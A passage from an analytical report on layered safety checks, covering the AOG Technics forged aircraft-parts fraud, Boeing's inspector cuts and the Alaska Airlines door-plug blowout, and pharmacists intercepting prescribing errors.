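AOG sold 60,234 parts with false certificates to 50 customers for about £6.9 million, or roughly £115 a part. Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Mastermind Jailed After Parts Fraud* notes that most were small items such as washers, seals and bolts. Investigators found 197 false certificates on Zamora's devices, about one for every 300 parts.

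TAP, whose paperwork Zamora had used for his first templates, began buying from AOG in April 2022 and bought 34,372 of the parts, more than half the total. Berberi (2026), in *The Great Airplane Engine Scam*, quotes a source who says TAP had for some time been watching a technician it suspected of misconduct, but does not say whether this was the same person. Burke (2026), in *Surrey man jailed for selling £7m of counterfeit aircraft parts*, reports that Portuguese authorities were still investigating in February 2026 and had three people in custody.

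Zamora said he believed all the parts were airworthy, but Picken replied that this was impossible to confirm without genuine papers. As of September 2023, the European regulator, EASA, had received no reports of problems caused by the parts (Fortune, 2023).

### The checks that the parts passed

In 2021 Transonic Aviation Consultants, a Florida firm, reviewed and accredited AOG itself, as Bloomberg's *Aircraft-Parts accreditor of AOG exits business, FAA says* reports. Transonic was one of four bodies the FAA accepted for its voluntary scheme. AOG had been selling parts with forged certificates for about two years when it was accredited.

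FAA officials watched Transonic carry out two audits in January 2024 and found that it was not following all of the scheme's procedures. Transonic left the scheme that month. The FAA's *Removal of Transonic Aviation Consultants from Advisory Circular (AC) 00-56B* let Transonic's existing accreditations run for up to another year and recommended no action on parts from the distributors it had accredited. That seems lenient, since the FAA had just found fault with the audits behind those accreditations.

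Other brokers then bought parts from AOG and resold them. In 2019 a Florida firm bought a turbine blade whose certificate was signed "Geoffrey Chirac", the name of an employee who did not exist. American Airlines never dealt with AOG, but it bought from suppliers that had, and it relied on the same records they did.

The parts ended up with repair shops and airlines. Ethiopian Airlines bought 5,627 of them, and TAP's workshop fitted AOG parts to 52 engines. CFM, whose certificates Zamora was forging, told Reuters that it had bought some of the parts for its own sites.

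The brokers, shops and airlines were mostly reading the same certificate, which one man could edit at home. A forgery good enough to satisfy the first reader would probably satisfy the next, so the extra readers added very little. Their shared trust in the document made this a common-cause failure. If all the checks had been independent, forgeries would have had little chance of getting past them so many times. Transonic's audit was a different sort of check, but it presumably relied on AOG's own records.

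People at each end of the chain also expected somebody else to check. Zamora said in his plea that he had understood buyers would make further checks on anything he supplied. That belief was convenient for him, but it may have been sincere. Picken replied that buyers were entitled to assume an approved inspector had already verified the parts.

Addison Schonland, an analyst at the consultancy AirInsight, told Berberi that the buyers had put saving money ahead of basic checks, and that looking at the regulators' lists would have shown them AOG was new and unknown. This criticism is reasonable for customers who bought in 2019 and 2020. It is weaker for later ones, because a buyer who looked AOG up on Transonic's website in June 2023 would have found a current certification number and been falsely reassured.

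### What was wrong with the forgeries

In September 2023 the FAA's *Unapproved Parts Notification* (2023) listed mistakes in the forged forms for a bushing for another GE engine, the CF6. The forger had described the part as "Bushing", where GE writes "BUSHING SHRD (IGV)", and had left out a standard passage on the installer's responsibilities. Some boxes contained bold type, which GE does not use there, and others lacked the grey shading that GE applies on forms for new parts.

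Anyone with a genuine GE form to compare could have spotted these differences. But a receiving clerk would have needed a reason to compare them and would have needed to know that GE never varied its format. The FAA published its list three months after Safran identified the first forgery. The notice also covers only one part number, and other forgeries may have been better. Picken called AOG's certificates "almost indistinguishable" from real ones.

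Some faults were not visible on the certificates, so buyers could find them only by asking the maker, whose records Zamora could not alter. When CFM checked the first suspect certificates against its own records, it found that the purchase-order numbers were fake and that it did not recognise the signature, according to Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Ordered To Provide Details Of Engine Parts Transactions*.

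### TAP's question

TAP and CFM had been discussing the correct configuration of a damper, a small part that reduces vibration, since February 2023. According to Picken, TAP mentioned around 21 June that it had also received these dampers from AOG, in new condition and with a Safran certificate. TAP passed on the details and was told that the person who had supposedly signed the certificate was not a Safran employee. Berberi writes that Safran needed only a few hours to establish this.

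Accounts differ on what made TAP suspicious. CFM told a London court that the part "appeared to be older than represented", according to Hepher and colleagues, and Berberi says technicians saw clear signs of wear while installing it. Burke, citing Britain's Serious Fraud Office, reports that a bolt would not fit an engine, and Aviation Week's editors give a similar account. Picken mentions neither wear nor a bad fit. CFM gave its version within months of the discovery and was a party to the conversation, so its version probably deserves the most weight. The accounts may be partly compatible, since a part in the wrong configuration might not fit.

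The difference matters for determining which check worked. Inspectors can look for wear on every delivery, and if the damper was visibly worn, TAP's receiving inspection had already missed it once. If the damper fit badly, the discovery was lucky, because a used part of the right type would have fit without trouble. If the subject came up during a discussion about configuration, the fraud was discovered partly because TAP happened to be talking to the maker about that part. There is similar doubt about the valsartan discovery.

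Zamora apologised for the "confusion", and his fictitious quality director asked for the parts back so that AOG could inspect them. TAP quarantined the dampers instead, gave Safran a list of everything it had bought from AOG, and on 13 July told the UK Civil Aviation Authority. This decision was at least as important as TAP's question. TAP could have returned the dampers, accepted replacements and considered the matter closed, which is roughly what Huahai's customer did with two bad batches in 2016.

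The British and European regulators published notices on 4 August. By early September, more than 30 organisations had found similar discrepancies, according to Hepher and colleagues. Many must have had the forged certificates on file for months or years, and could find them once they knew which supplier to look for.

### Who paid and who gained

The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* puts the losses at £39.3 million. That figure covers only some of the affected companies. They accounted for £4.38 million of AOG's sales, so each pound of those sales led to about £9 of losses. American Airlines bore more than half of the losses. It found AOG parts in 28 engines and spent $29.2 million, including $15.9 million to lease 23 replacement engines. Zamora's lawyer warned that the airline's figures might count some losses twice, for example by including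 both leased engines and lost profits. The lost profits were $0.4 million, so any double counting between those two items was small.

CFM had counted 126 affected engines by October 2023. Berberi gives a later figure of about 200, less than 1% of the CFM56 engines in service. Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. In February 2026 Picken sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison and barred him from acting as a company director for eight years.

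TAP lost about €6.6 million, nearly half of it from work that its shop had to turn away while it replaced parts. At roughly 86p to the euro, this is about a seventh of the recorded total. TAP had fitted AOG parts to 52 engines, about a quarter of the 200, and some of those 52 belonged to other airlines. So TAP's question led to the removal of doubtful parts from some 150 engines for which it had no responsibility. Their operators had to pay for the repairs, but they paid nothing for the warning. Companies that would later have bought from AOG gained even more, because they avoided the repairs as well.

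Unlike the losses in the worked example, most of these losses arose when people found the errors. If nobody had questioned the parts, the airlines would have paid nothing extra until one failed, and perhaps none would have failed. Because companies must remove suspect parts as soon as they identify them, a repair shop that begins to doubt a part it has already fitted to fifty engines has a financial reason not to ask about it. TAP asked anyway, though it may not have known how large the bill would be.

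Asking the maker about the certificates before the first purchase would have cost far less than finding the forgeries later. Suppose an enquiry about a new supplier's certificate costs €200 in staff time. TAP eventually lost €6.6 million, so the enquiry would be worth making even if only one new supplier in 33,000 were a forger. The industry as a whole lost about €46 million, which lowers the break-even rate to one in 230,000. This assumes that the enquiry exposes the forger and that somebody would otherwise find the parts later, at the same cost. A careful forger might send genuine certificates at first, so a buyer would need to repeat the enquiry occasionally.

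Even with those allowances, a buyer that cared only about its own money had good reason to ask, so free riding is a poor explanation for why so few did. A better explanation is that buyers thought an approved inspector had already done the checking and that there was almost no chance of a forgery.

### The industry's response

Eight large companies, including Airbus, Boeing, GE Aerospace, Safran and American Airlines, founded the Aviation Supply Chain Integrity Coalition in February 2024. That October it published 13 recommendations on accrediting suppliers, verifying documents and tracing parts that have no serial number. Companies were meant to carry out five of them within two years.

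GE Aerospace's *Aviation Coalition Report Shows Progress Implementing Recommendations to Prevent Unapproved Parts* (2025) summarises a survey of coalition members and others in the industry. In the survey, 90% of respondents were using suppliers that met voluntary accreditation standards. Nearly 90% had improved their training or were doing so, and 70% had taken some action towards digital certificates or other digital verification tools. The other 30% said they intended to.

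These figures measure activity and are weak evidence of whether a forger would now fail. The one on accreditation is the least reassuring, because AOG had been accredited too. Better audits would make accreditation more useful, and according to the update, accreditors have begun to check competence as well as records. But the survey does not include the number of false certificates caught or how often receiving staff miss one. Companies that answer a coalition's survey are also probably more careful than the average buyer from a small broker.

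A tool that GE is introducing in its own repair shops looks more useful. It checks that the person who signed a certificate exists, works for the company named and has the authority to sign. It would probably have caught "Geoffrey Chirac" in 2019, and the damper's certificate as soon as it arrived. It might not have caught Zamora's earliest forgeries if he changed the description of the part and left a real inspector's signature in place. Catching those requires comparing the whole certificate with the issuer's copy. GE also uses AI to check that the data on its repair paperwork are valid and match other records, and this system could make the comparison if those records include the issuer's own.

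Regulators have changed much less. Sean Broderick, Aviation Week's safety editor, describes their response as routine, saying they issued notices about suspect parts but changed few rules. He adds that the industry tends to prefer this because it fears detailed regulations would not match its best practice. But a voluntary programme does little to stop a shop that is short of bolts from buying them from a cheap supplier.

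### What a digital certificate can check

Boeing sent Southwest Airlines the first electronic release certificate from one of its battery shops in September 2025, according to Aviation Week. Such certificates carry a digital signature, a code that lets the recipient confirm who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since. Zamora's method of editing a PDF would no longer work. The signature adds a real check because it depends on the issuer's signing key, which a broker does not control.

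But a signature cannot show that the part in the box is the one the inspector examined. A dishonest broker could buy a new bolt with a genuine electronic certificate, keep the bolt and send out a used bolt with the certificate. Serial numbers make this harder, since the number on the part has to match the one on the certificate. Bolts, washers and seals often have no serial numbers, and AOG sold tens of thousands of them. A system that recorded how many parts each certificate covered, and who currently owned them, could at least stop a broker from selling 300 bolts on a certificate for 100. The coalition has recommendations for parts without serial numbers, but Aviation Week's editors expect them to take longer.

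Digital certificates also do little against a dishonest employee who is allowed to issue them. The TAP technician could only supply copies of other people's certificates, but someone with access to a signing key could produce false ones that every buyer's software would accept. The buyers would again share a single point of failure.

Somebody therefore still has to look at the part. StandardAero, a repair company and founding member of the coalition, has strengthened this human check by making training in how to accept parts compulsory for all staff who receive them. Other firms may spend less time on receiving inspections because they have the electronic certificate. Even if they keep their inspectors, those inspectors may look less closely at a part after a computer has approved its papers, much as the students did when they inspected circuit boards after a robot. If CFM's account is right,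 TAP's case began with a damper that looked too old for its certificate. A valid digital signature on that certificate might have made the technicians less likely to question the damper, even though it would have looked just as old.

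## Aviation: Boeing's plan to remove factory inspections

In January 2019 Boeing planned to cut up to 900 of the roughly 3,000 quality inspectors at its factories around Seattle. These inspectors examine a mechanic's finished work and sign off on it before the aircraft moves on. According to *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work* (Gates, 2024), Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, the vice president of quality, drew up the plan, called "Quality Transformation". Under the plan, many mechanics would have verified their own work, and inspectors would have checked only a sample.

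Boeing abandoned most or all of the job cuts and later restored many of the checks. Then, in January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts were missing. The official findings do not attribute the blowout to the 2019 plan, but they describe in unusual detail how a factory check can be skipped even though nobody decided to remove it.

### Building quality in

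Boeing wanted to prevent mistakes rather than find them afterwards by inspection. Gates's *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* describes a plan to redesign tasks so that mechanics would get them right first time, and to monitor quality with smart tools and digital tracking. For example, a wrench can record how tightly it turns each bolt, which an inspector who arrives later may not be able to see. Car makers such as Toyota have long taken this approach, using fixtures that accept a part only the right way round.

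Redesigning a job so that mechanics make fewer errors can protect customers better than inspecting the work. Suppose mechanics get five jobs in 100 wrong and inspectors miss a fifth of the errors, so one bad job in 100 gets through. If a redesign cuts the mechanics' error rate below 1%, fewer bad jobs get through even without an inspector. Keeping the inspector as well would make customers safer still, but the inspector would catch less than one error per 100 jobs instead of four, for the same wages. Boeing also pointed out that mechanics would no longer have to wait for an inspector.

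A second check can also make the first one worse. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) describes an FAA audit from early that year. One mechanic could not take a required measurement because of the floor layout, but he marked the step complete anyway because it "gets checked at the final door check". A second check is also less effective when the inspector has got used to a bad practice. Another mechanic had for at least three years measured gaps with a piece of ruler that he kept in his wallet, and a quality inspector had seen him do it.

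Boeing said it would remove inspections only from "stable" processes, meaning those with few defects, and would keep them for critical safety operations. Auditors would continue to sample the work, and full inspection would return wherever the results were poor. The plan was reasonable if the redesigned tasks worked and the defect records were accurate.

### A second set of eyes

The inspectors and their union, the International Association of Machinists, doubted the defect records. A process counts as stable when inspectors report few defects, but inspectors may be finding defects without recording them. The union said managers were pressing inspectors to ask mechanics informally to fix faults instead of documenting them. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024),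 the FAA had by 2019 confirmed several cases in which Boeing failed to document defects, though Boeing called the cases isolated.

This seems to be the union's best argument. When an inspector has a fault fixed informally, the aircraft leaves in good order and the recorded defect rate falls. That makes the inspection look unnecessary even though it works, and if the company removes it, the faults stay in the aircraft.

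Jon Holden, who led the union's Seattle-area district, said Boeing should remove inspections only after extensive studies had shown extremely low defect rates, and that it had produced no such studies. The union's interest in its members' jobs does not make the request for studies unreasonable.

Both sides found support in an audit from the last three months of 2018. It covered electrical grounding, which lets lightning or static pass safely out of the airframe, on the 747, 767 and 777. Auditors watched 1,200 of about 60,000 jobs and found 93% done correctly, below the 95% Boeing required. Inspectors said this proved the need to check work as mechanics finished it. Boeing replied that the system had "worked as designed" because it had exposed a problem. Under Boeing's rules, inspectors now had to go back to checking every job in that category until ten aircraft in a row met the standard.

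Boeing was right that sampling had identified a poor process. But if the sample was representative, mechanics had done about 4,200 of the 60,000 jobs wrongly, and the auditors had seen about 84 of those. The true number may have been higher than 4,200, since people tend to take more care when an auditor is watching. Even the 95% target would have allowed 3,000 bad jobs.

Boeing responded that checks later on the assembly line would make sure the finished aircraft conformed completely. That may have been true in this case, but it made those later checks much more important, and a company that is cutting inspections throughout a factory cannot keep relying on later ones.

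Sampling is good at finding recurring faults, such as those from a badly set tool or a confusing instruction, but it is likely to miss a single slip on one aircraft because the auditor will almost certainly not be there when it happens.

### What became of the plan

The FAA had objected to similar changes for years. In a November 2017 letter to Gonzalez-Beltran, it told Boeing that replacing inspections with "verifications", which rely on data instead of a physical examination, did not meet its rules. Boeing nevertheless said in 2019 that the FAA understood and endorsed its changes.

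In May 2021 the FAA sent Boeing another letter, about its "Verification Optimization" programme. The FAA had found no process describing how Boeing decided that a mandatory inspection could be removed. It also found that Boeing had given inspection work to manufacturing staff who lacked the right training, and that some procedures let inspectors accept a functional test based on its paperwork, without having watched the test.

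The FAA does not seem to have opposed the idea in principle. An FAA manager told accident investigators that the agency had not minded who did the inspecting as long as somebody did, but that the new people were less skilled than the old ones. Elizabeth Lund, who later became Boeing's head of quality, told the investigators that the company was undoing much of the programme and had not properly considered all the risks. The FAA has since accepted Boeing's corrective action, but it took no action on aircraft already built under the reduced inspections.

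Accounts conflict on whether Boeing cut the 900 inspector jobs, but its denial is better supported. Boeing said in January 2024 that it "did not reduce these (900) inspector roles" and had reinstated any checks removed under the plan. Gates agrees that the job cuts did not happen, and attributes this to the union's opposition and the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. AviationPros' *Before Boeing CEO Hearing, Senate Releases New Claims of 737 Max Fraud* describes the plan as "largely dropped", so some cuts may have happened. The Senate staff's September 2024 memo says Boeing eliminated 900 inspectors, but it cites only the staff's June memo, which reports that Boeing aimed to do so.

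Boeing's statement about the checks is harder to confirm. An anonymous whistleblower told Senate staff in June 2024 that Boeing had restored many inspections but that some processes still had none. The FAA's audit that year found a quality record with no inspector's decision on it, and the manager said the shop had no inspector. At Boeing's plant in South Carolina, specially trained mechanics could sign off one another's work when inspectors were short, such as over holidays. None of this necessarily contradicts Boeing, which spoke only of checks removed "as part of that initiative".

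The gaps Boeing found in 787 fuselages are weak evidence that cutting inspectors caused defects, though people sometimes cite them against the plan. Boeing began finding the gaps in 2020 and stopped nearly all deliveries from that autumn until August 2022, and Gonzalez-Beltran left the company. At least part of the problem probably predates the plan. In *FAA Oversight of Boeing’s Broken Safety Culture*, Whitaker (2024) testified as head of the FAA that the agency had responded to existing reports in 2019 by ordering a review of shimming, the use of thin fillers to close such gaps. The joints also proved much stronger than the rules required, though the FAA ordered repeated inspections of aircraft in service. The episode does show how expensive a late discovery can be.

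### How four bolts went missing

The panel that came off in 2024 was a door plug, which fills an opening where some versions of the 737 have an exit. It is about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. Twelve stops keep it from moving outwards, but it can clear them by sliding up, and four bolts prevent that. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reconstructs what happened to the bolts. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

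Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, closed the plug in Kansas in July 2023 and secured it with all four bolts. The fuselage reached Boeing's factory at Renton, near Seattle, on 31 August. The next day Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug. One of Spirit's suppliers had installed them, so Spirit's contractors at Renton had to replace them.

On 6 September a Spirit mechanic and a Spirit quality inspector both recorded that the rivets had been replaced. Boeing's quality staff looked and found that somebody had only painted over them. The mechanic later said he had confused the aircraft with another one. Two days later Spirit declared the damage acceptable, and Boeing again refused to accept it. By then Boeing's check had caught an error that two people at the supplier had signed for.

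Replacing the rivets meant opening the plug, which only Boeing staff were allowed to do. Boeing's procedure called for a removal record because inspectors had already accepted the installation that would be disturbed. The record would have listed the steps for putting everything back and required an inspector's signature at the end. A 17 September entry in Boeing's message log was a reminder to write one first.

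Somebody opened the plug the next morning without a removal record. The door team's only member with long experience of plugs was on leave. None of the door staff known to have been at the aircraft that morning had ever opened a plug. Nobody who spoke to the investigators said they knew who had opened this one.

Somebody closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when no member of the door team was on shift. At about 6.39 pm, Boeing employees discussing how to refit the interior exchanged a photograph showing the closed plug with bolts missing from the three visible positions.

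By the next day, wall panels covered the plug. A quality inspector then gave final approval to the work in that area without looking at the aircraft, because her task was to confirm that every recorded step of the rivet repair had a signature, and every one did. The records did not mention the plug, though they were genuine, unlike the forged documents that the buyers of AOG's parts had relied on.

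Boeing delivered the aircraft to Alaska Airlines about three months before the accident. Over many flights, the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch. Even when the plug was at its highest position, the gap around it was only about half an inch wider than normal, so pilots walking round the aircraft were unlikely to notice. On 5 January 2024, soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon, the plug came off at about 14,800 feet. The two seats closest to the hole were empty, and all 177 people on board survived, with eight minor injuries.

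Either of the two lower bolts could have held the plug on its own, so the design had plenty of redundancy. But opening the plug required removing all four bolts, and there was a common-cause failure when whoever closed it put none of them back.

### Is there a link to the 2019 plan?

The NTSB did not mention Boeing's plan to remove inspections in its findings or its statement of probable cause. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its procedure for removing parts, and named ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing cause.

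In September 2023 Boeing's rules still required an inspection after anyone reopened a door plug. The inspection did not happen because no one had created the document that should have triggered it. Another 900 inspectors would not have helped unless one of them had known that the plug had been reopened.

The instructions for removal records ran to more than 50 pages and gave more exceptions than cases in which staff needed a record. Boeing had substantially revised them 11 times in ten years. The FAA knew of 16 compliance problems involving the procedure since 2018. Yet in the year to September 2023, its inspectors recorded 68 alleged breaches at Renton, and none referred to the procedure.

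Boeing's workforce had also become less experienced. The company lost experienced people after the MAX crashes and during the pandemic, then hired quickly from 2022. One executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to between 25% and 30% within a decade. The NTSB criticised Boeing for never assessing the risk of this change.

One FAA manager told investigators that eliminating inspectors and inspections in 2019 and 2020 "could have been impactful" for quality, but this is too vague to be strong evidence. The inspector's approval at Renton resembles the practice of accepting tests on paperwork alone, which the FAA complained about in 2021, but that does not show that one led to the other.

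Boeing's records cannot show how often this kind of error happened. They listed 62 occasions since 2018 on which staff had opened or removed a plug during production, all properly documented, but a search of the records would miss any undocumented cases, as it missed this one. Inspections of the aircraft are better evidence. After the accident the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft, and inspectors found all four bolts on every plug they examined. The mistake was therefore rare, although Alaska and United both reported loose parts on their aircraft. In the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the same weaknesses could just as easily have produced other defects.

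The accident is still relevant to the 2019 argument. From the start of 2022 until this aircraft was built, Renton recorded plug openings on only six aeroplanes, so an auditor sampling 2% of jobs would almost certainly have missed this opening. Boeing's inspectors missed it too, because neither sampling nor inspection protects against work that is not recorded in the system.

### Customers and regulators in the factory

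Alaska Airlines had not worked on the door plug, but the missed inspection led to the grounding of its 737-9s for most of January. The FAA also capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month, compared with 52 in 2018. Boeing had been building 30 to 38 a month before the accident, so the cap mainly kept it from increasing production.

Several organisations then added checks. Alaska announced within days that it would increase its oversight of its aircraft on Boeing's production line. Boeing opened its factory and Spirit's to airlines, and Michigan Public's *Amid scrutiny, Boeing promises more quality checks. But is it enough?* reports that Alaska and United could send their own inspectors. Alaska also tightened its inspections of newly delivered aircraft.

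A customer's inspector is more useful in the factory than at delivery. Anyone standing beside the door plug on the evening of 19 September could have seen the empty bolt holes, but by delivery an inspector would have had to remove a wall panel to see them.

However, without a record of the removal, an airline's inspector would have had no more reason than Boeing's to look at that plug. An airline may also protect only itself, as Huahai's customer did in 2016. If several airlines each pay people to watch the same production line, together they may well spend more than Boeing would on a good inspection.

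The FAA sent about 35 people to audit Boeing and Spirit for six weeks. They reported 97 alleged breaches at Boeing and 21 at Spirit. Before the accident, the agency had assigned five inspectors to 737 production. Afterwards, it put more inspectors in the factories, began hiring at least 15 more, and added inspections at critical points of the build.

Boeing added its own inspections at nine points, and Spirit began checking the plug bolts before shipping a fuselage. Boeing also stopped aircraft from moving down the line with important work unfinished, unless somebody had assessed the risk.

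New members of the door team must now perform each of their listed tasks ten times under supervision. If opening a plug is one of those tasks, a trainee who waited for real cases could take a couple of years to finish, based on the rate of plug openings Renton recorded before the accident.

It is less clear that conditions on the factory floor have changed. When Boeing surveyed about 2,100 manufacturing staff in May 2024, only 47% responded favourably to a statement that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards. The next month Boeing revised its inspection instructions but still let authorised staff rely on data that mechanics had collected. The FAA approved the revision, although the union says the agency had rejected the same idea four times since 2017. Part of the 2019 dispute has therefore continued under a different name.

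The most promising change is to the plug itself. Boeing and Spirit have designed two extra devices that hold it down even if all four bolts are missing, and the wall panels will not fit unless the devices are engaged. Removed bolts will hang from cords, so that anyone can see they are not in place. In May 2025 Boeing expected to start fitting the design to new aircraft in 2026, once it was certified, and to offer a retrofit for those already flying. The NTSB asked the FAA to make the retrofit compulsory.

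Boeing promised this kind of improvement in 2019, a task redesigned so that the mistake is hard to make. It would have caught this error without a removal record, an experienced mechanic or an inspector. But Boeing designed it after the accident, and the 2019 plan would have cut inspectors over two years whether or not the redesigned tasks had been shown to work by then. Holden asked Boeing to show the results before cutting inspectors, which would have been safer.

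## Pharmaceuticals: pharmacists who catch prescribers' errors

A high-street pharmacist who questions a doctor's prescription usually works for a different firm from the doctor, whereas Boeing employed both the mechanics and the inspectors in its factories. The doctor's clinic pays nothing for the pharmacist's check, and the pharmacy can weaken it without telling the clinic. Pharmacists record many of the prescriptions they change, so researchers can count these changes but not the errors that pharmacists miss.

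### From the clinic to the patient

Suppose a general practitioner prescribes naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, for a sore knee. The doctor sends the order electronically to a pharmacy, where a pharmacist reads it and staff pick and label the pack for the patient to take home. The patient may already have apixaban, which a cardiologist at another clinic prescribed to prevent blood clots. Taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding, and the general practitioner may not know about the apixaban. The pharmacist will see it on the pharmacy's records if the patient collected it there, and can ask the patient about other medicines at the counter.

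The pharmacist usually cannot see the doctor's examination findings, the blood tests or the reasons for choosing the drug, and often does not know the diagnosis. A dose that looks too low may be deliberate because the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly. Doctor and pharmacist therefore tend to miss different errors, so together they may miss fewer than multiplying their separate miss rates would predict.

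### What community pharmacists change

*Pharmaceutical interventions on prescriptions in Norwegian community and hospital pharmacies* (Vik, Weidemann and colleagues, 2020) used existing pharmacy records, so the pharmacists did not know at the time that they would be studied. Eleven community pharmacies from one chain dispensed 155,772 prescriptions in three months of 2016 and recorded 740 interventions of potential clinical importance, about 0.5% of prescriptions. The researchers defined importance by the type of change and did not rate the severity of each case.

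Many of the 740 were not corrections of errors. Pharmacists changed the formulation 219 times, and 260 cases were miscellaneous, including smaller tablets for people who had trouble swallowing. They corrected the strength 163 times and the dose 38 times. They recorded only two drug interactions, so catches like the naproxen example seem to be rare, or pharmacists seldom write them down.

The study's estimate that Norwegian pharmacists prevent more than 400,000 potentially important prescribing errors a year is probably too high. It comes from applying a rate of 0.8% to the country's 52 million prescriptions, but that rate combines community pharmacies with four hospital pharmacies, which intervened more often and supplied over 40% of the sample. If community pharmacies fill nearly all prescriptions, their rate alone gives about 250,000. Leaving out formulation changes and miscellaneous cases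 reduces this to about 90,000. On the other hand, busy pharmacists probably fail to record some of the errors they correct.

Norwegian pharmacies earn a higher mark-up when they substitute a cheaper generic drug, which they did on 34% of all prescriptions in the study, but they earn nothing extra for correcting a dose. Vik and colleagues cite a French estimate that each euro spent on pharmacists' reviews could save €5.09 of public health spending. If that is even roughly right, most of the benefit of a careful review goes to the patient and the health service, and a pharmacy that considers only its own profit will put too little effort into reviews.

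### Pharmacists inside hospitals

A hospital pharmacist and the prescriber usually have the same employer, so the hospital gains directly when the pharmacist prevents a longer stay. The pharmacist may also have access to the patient's notes. The Norwegian hospital pharmacies in the study, which dispensed to patients living at home, recorded clinically important interventions on 1.3% of prescriptions. Part of the gap with community pharmacies may come from hospital staff recording more, since just over half of their interventions were classed as miscellaneous. Without that category, the hospital rate is still about double the community rate, at 0.6% against 0.3%.

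Three other studies each took place in a single hospital. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* (Yang, Liao and colleagues, 2019) covered three months at a women and children's hospital in Xiamen, China, where pharmacists reviewed every outpatient prescription before dispensing, at a rate of about 60 an hour each. *Pharmacists’ Interventions on Electronic Prescriptions from Various Specialty Wards* (Ooi, Zainal and colleagues, 2021) counted pharmacists' interventions for inpatients over a year at a Malaysian public hospital. *A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists’ impact on prescribing errors* (Kessemeier, Meyn and colleagues, 2019) compared a German surgical intensive care unit before and after pharmacists joined its staff.

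| Study | Setting | Denominator | Rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vik and colleagues | 11 community pharmacies, Norway | 155,772 prescriptions | 0.5% with important interventions | Not rated case by case |
| Vik and colleagues | 4 hospital pharmacies, Norway | 119,567 prescriptions | 1.3% with important interventions | Not rated case by case |
| Yang and colleagues | Hospital outpatients, China | 150,611 prescriptions | 0.34% with errors | 14% of errors severe |
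| Ooi and colleagues | Hospital inpatients, Malaysia | 357,760 prescriptions | 3.3% with interventions | Not rated |
| Kessemeier and colleagues | Intensive care, Germany, before pharmacists joined | 11,755 daily drug reviews | 14.1% with errors | 70% of errors potentially severe |

The German study comes closest to showing what happens without the check. In the first phase, a pharmacist reviewed patients' records after discharge and found 1,660 errors that a senior physician or outside expert confirmed. Pharmacists then began reviewing the unit's prescriptions on weekday mornings, and the error rate fell from 14.1% to 5.1%. It fell to 3.3% when a pharmacist also joined the daily ward round and so learned about planned operations and scans.

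The study had no comparison unit without pharmacists over the same months, and the pharmacists being evaluated also counted the errors. They counted an error again each day it went uncorrected, so a mistake that lasted five days counted five times, but only once if a pharmacist had it corrected on the first day. The fall to 5.1% therefore does not mean that doctors made 64% fewer mistakes, although the early correction in this example does spare the patient four days on the wrong treatment.

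Some of the improvement came from the doctors, however. The pharmacists went over each week's errors with them, and the number of errors fell from 348 in the first two months of reviews to 274 in the next two. A community pharmacist who telephones a clinic about one prescription has much less chance to teach the prescriber.

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the spread in the table comes from what researchers counted as an error. Nearly half of the errors in Xiamen were missing secondary diagnoses, which a Norwegian pharmacist would not have recorded as prescribing errors. Vik and colleagues did not count "use as directed" as an error, though other researchers do. They cite a study of an American pharmacy chain that found potentially harmful errors in 0.9% of prescriptions, and a rate of 4.4% when it included unclear or missing dosage information.

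Severity ratings are not comparable either. In Xiamen, two investigators judged what would have happened if each error had reached the patient, and rated 76 of the 534 errors as severe, about one for every 2,000 prescriptions. In the German unit, an error counted as potentially severe if it might have raised the risk of death, damaged an organ or lengthened the stay, or if it added more than €100 a day to costs. The unit's patients were also much sicker than typical outpatients and took about 13 drugs each.

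How often pharmacists intervene also depends on how closely they check. Ooi and colleagues found that pharmacists intervened on 6.2% of prescriptions on Malaysian wards that had their own pharmacist, compared with 1.0% on wards that did not. If both groups of wards had prescribing problems equally often, pharmacists reading orders from elsewhere missed at least 84% of the problems a ward pharmacist would have raised. The true gap is probably smaller, because hospitals are likely to send ward pharmacists where prescribing is most complicated. Still, a low intervention rate can reflect weak checking as well as good prescribing.

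For the same reason, an intervention rate alone does not show what share of errors pharmacists miss. Pharmacists who correct 500 of every 100,000 prescriptions miss 20% of the faulty ones if 625 contain errors, and 90% if 5,000 do.

Researchers can measure a miss rate by planting errors. For the Chicago Tribune investigation *Pharmacies miss half of dangerous drug combinations* (Roe, Long and King, 2016), reporters took prescriptions for pairs of drugs that interact dangerously to 255 pharmacies. In 52% of the tests, staff sold both drugs without mentioning the interaction. This miss rate applies to one difficult type of error, not to errors in general, but it suggests that the low count in Norway, where only two interactions were recorded, may be due more to pharmacists missing interactions than to prescribers rarely causing them.

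Estimates for a whole health system are cruder. Elliott, Camacho and colleagues (2021), in *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden of medication error in England*, estimate that 237 million medication errors occur in England each year, 72% of them with little or no potential for harm. They attribute about 21% to prescribing, 16% to dispensing and 54% to giving or taking the medicine, with most of the rest in monitoring. So pharmacies make many errors as well as catching them, and more than half of all errors arise after the pharmacist has finished. But the estimate combines separate studies of each stage and does not follow individual prescriptions, so it cannot show what share of prescribing errors reach patients.

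### When a second look adds little

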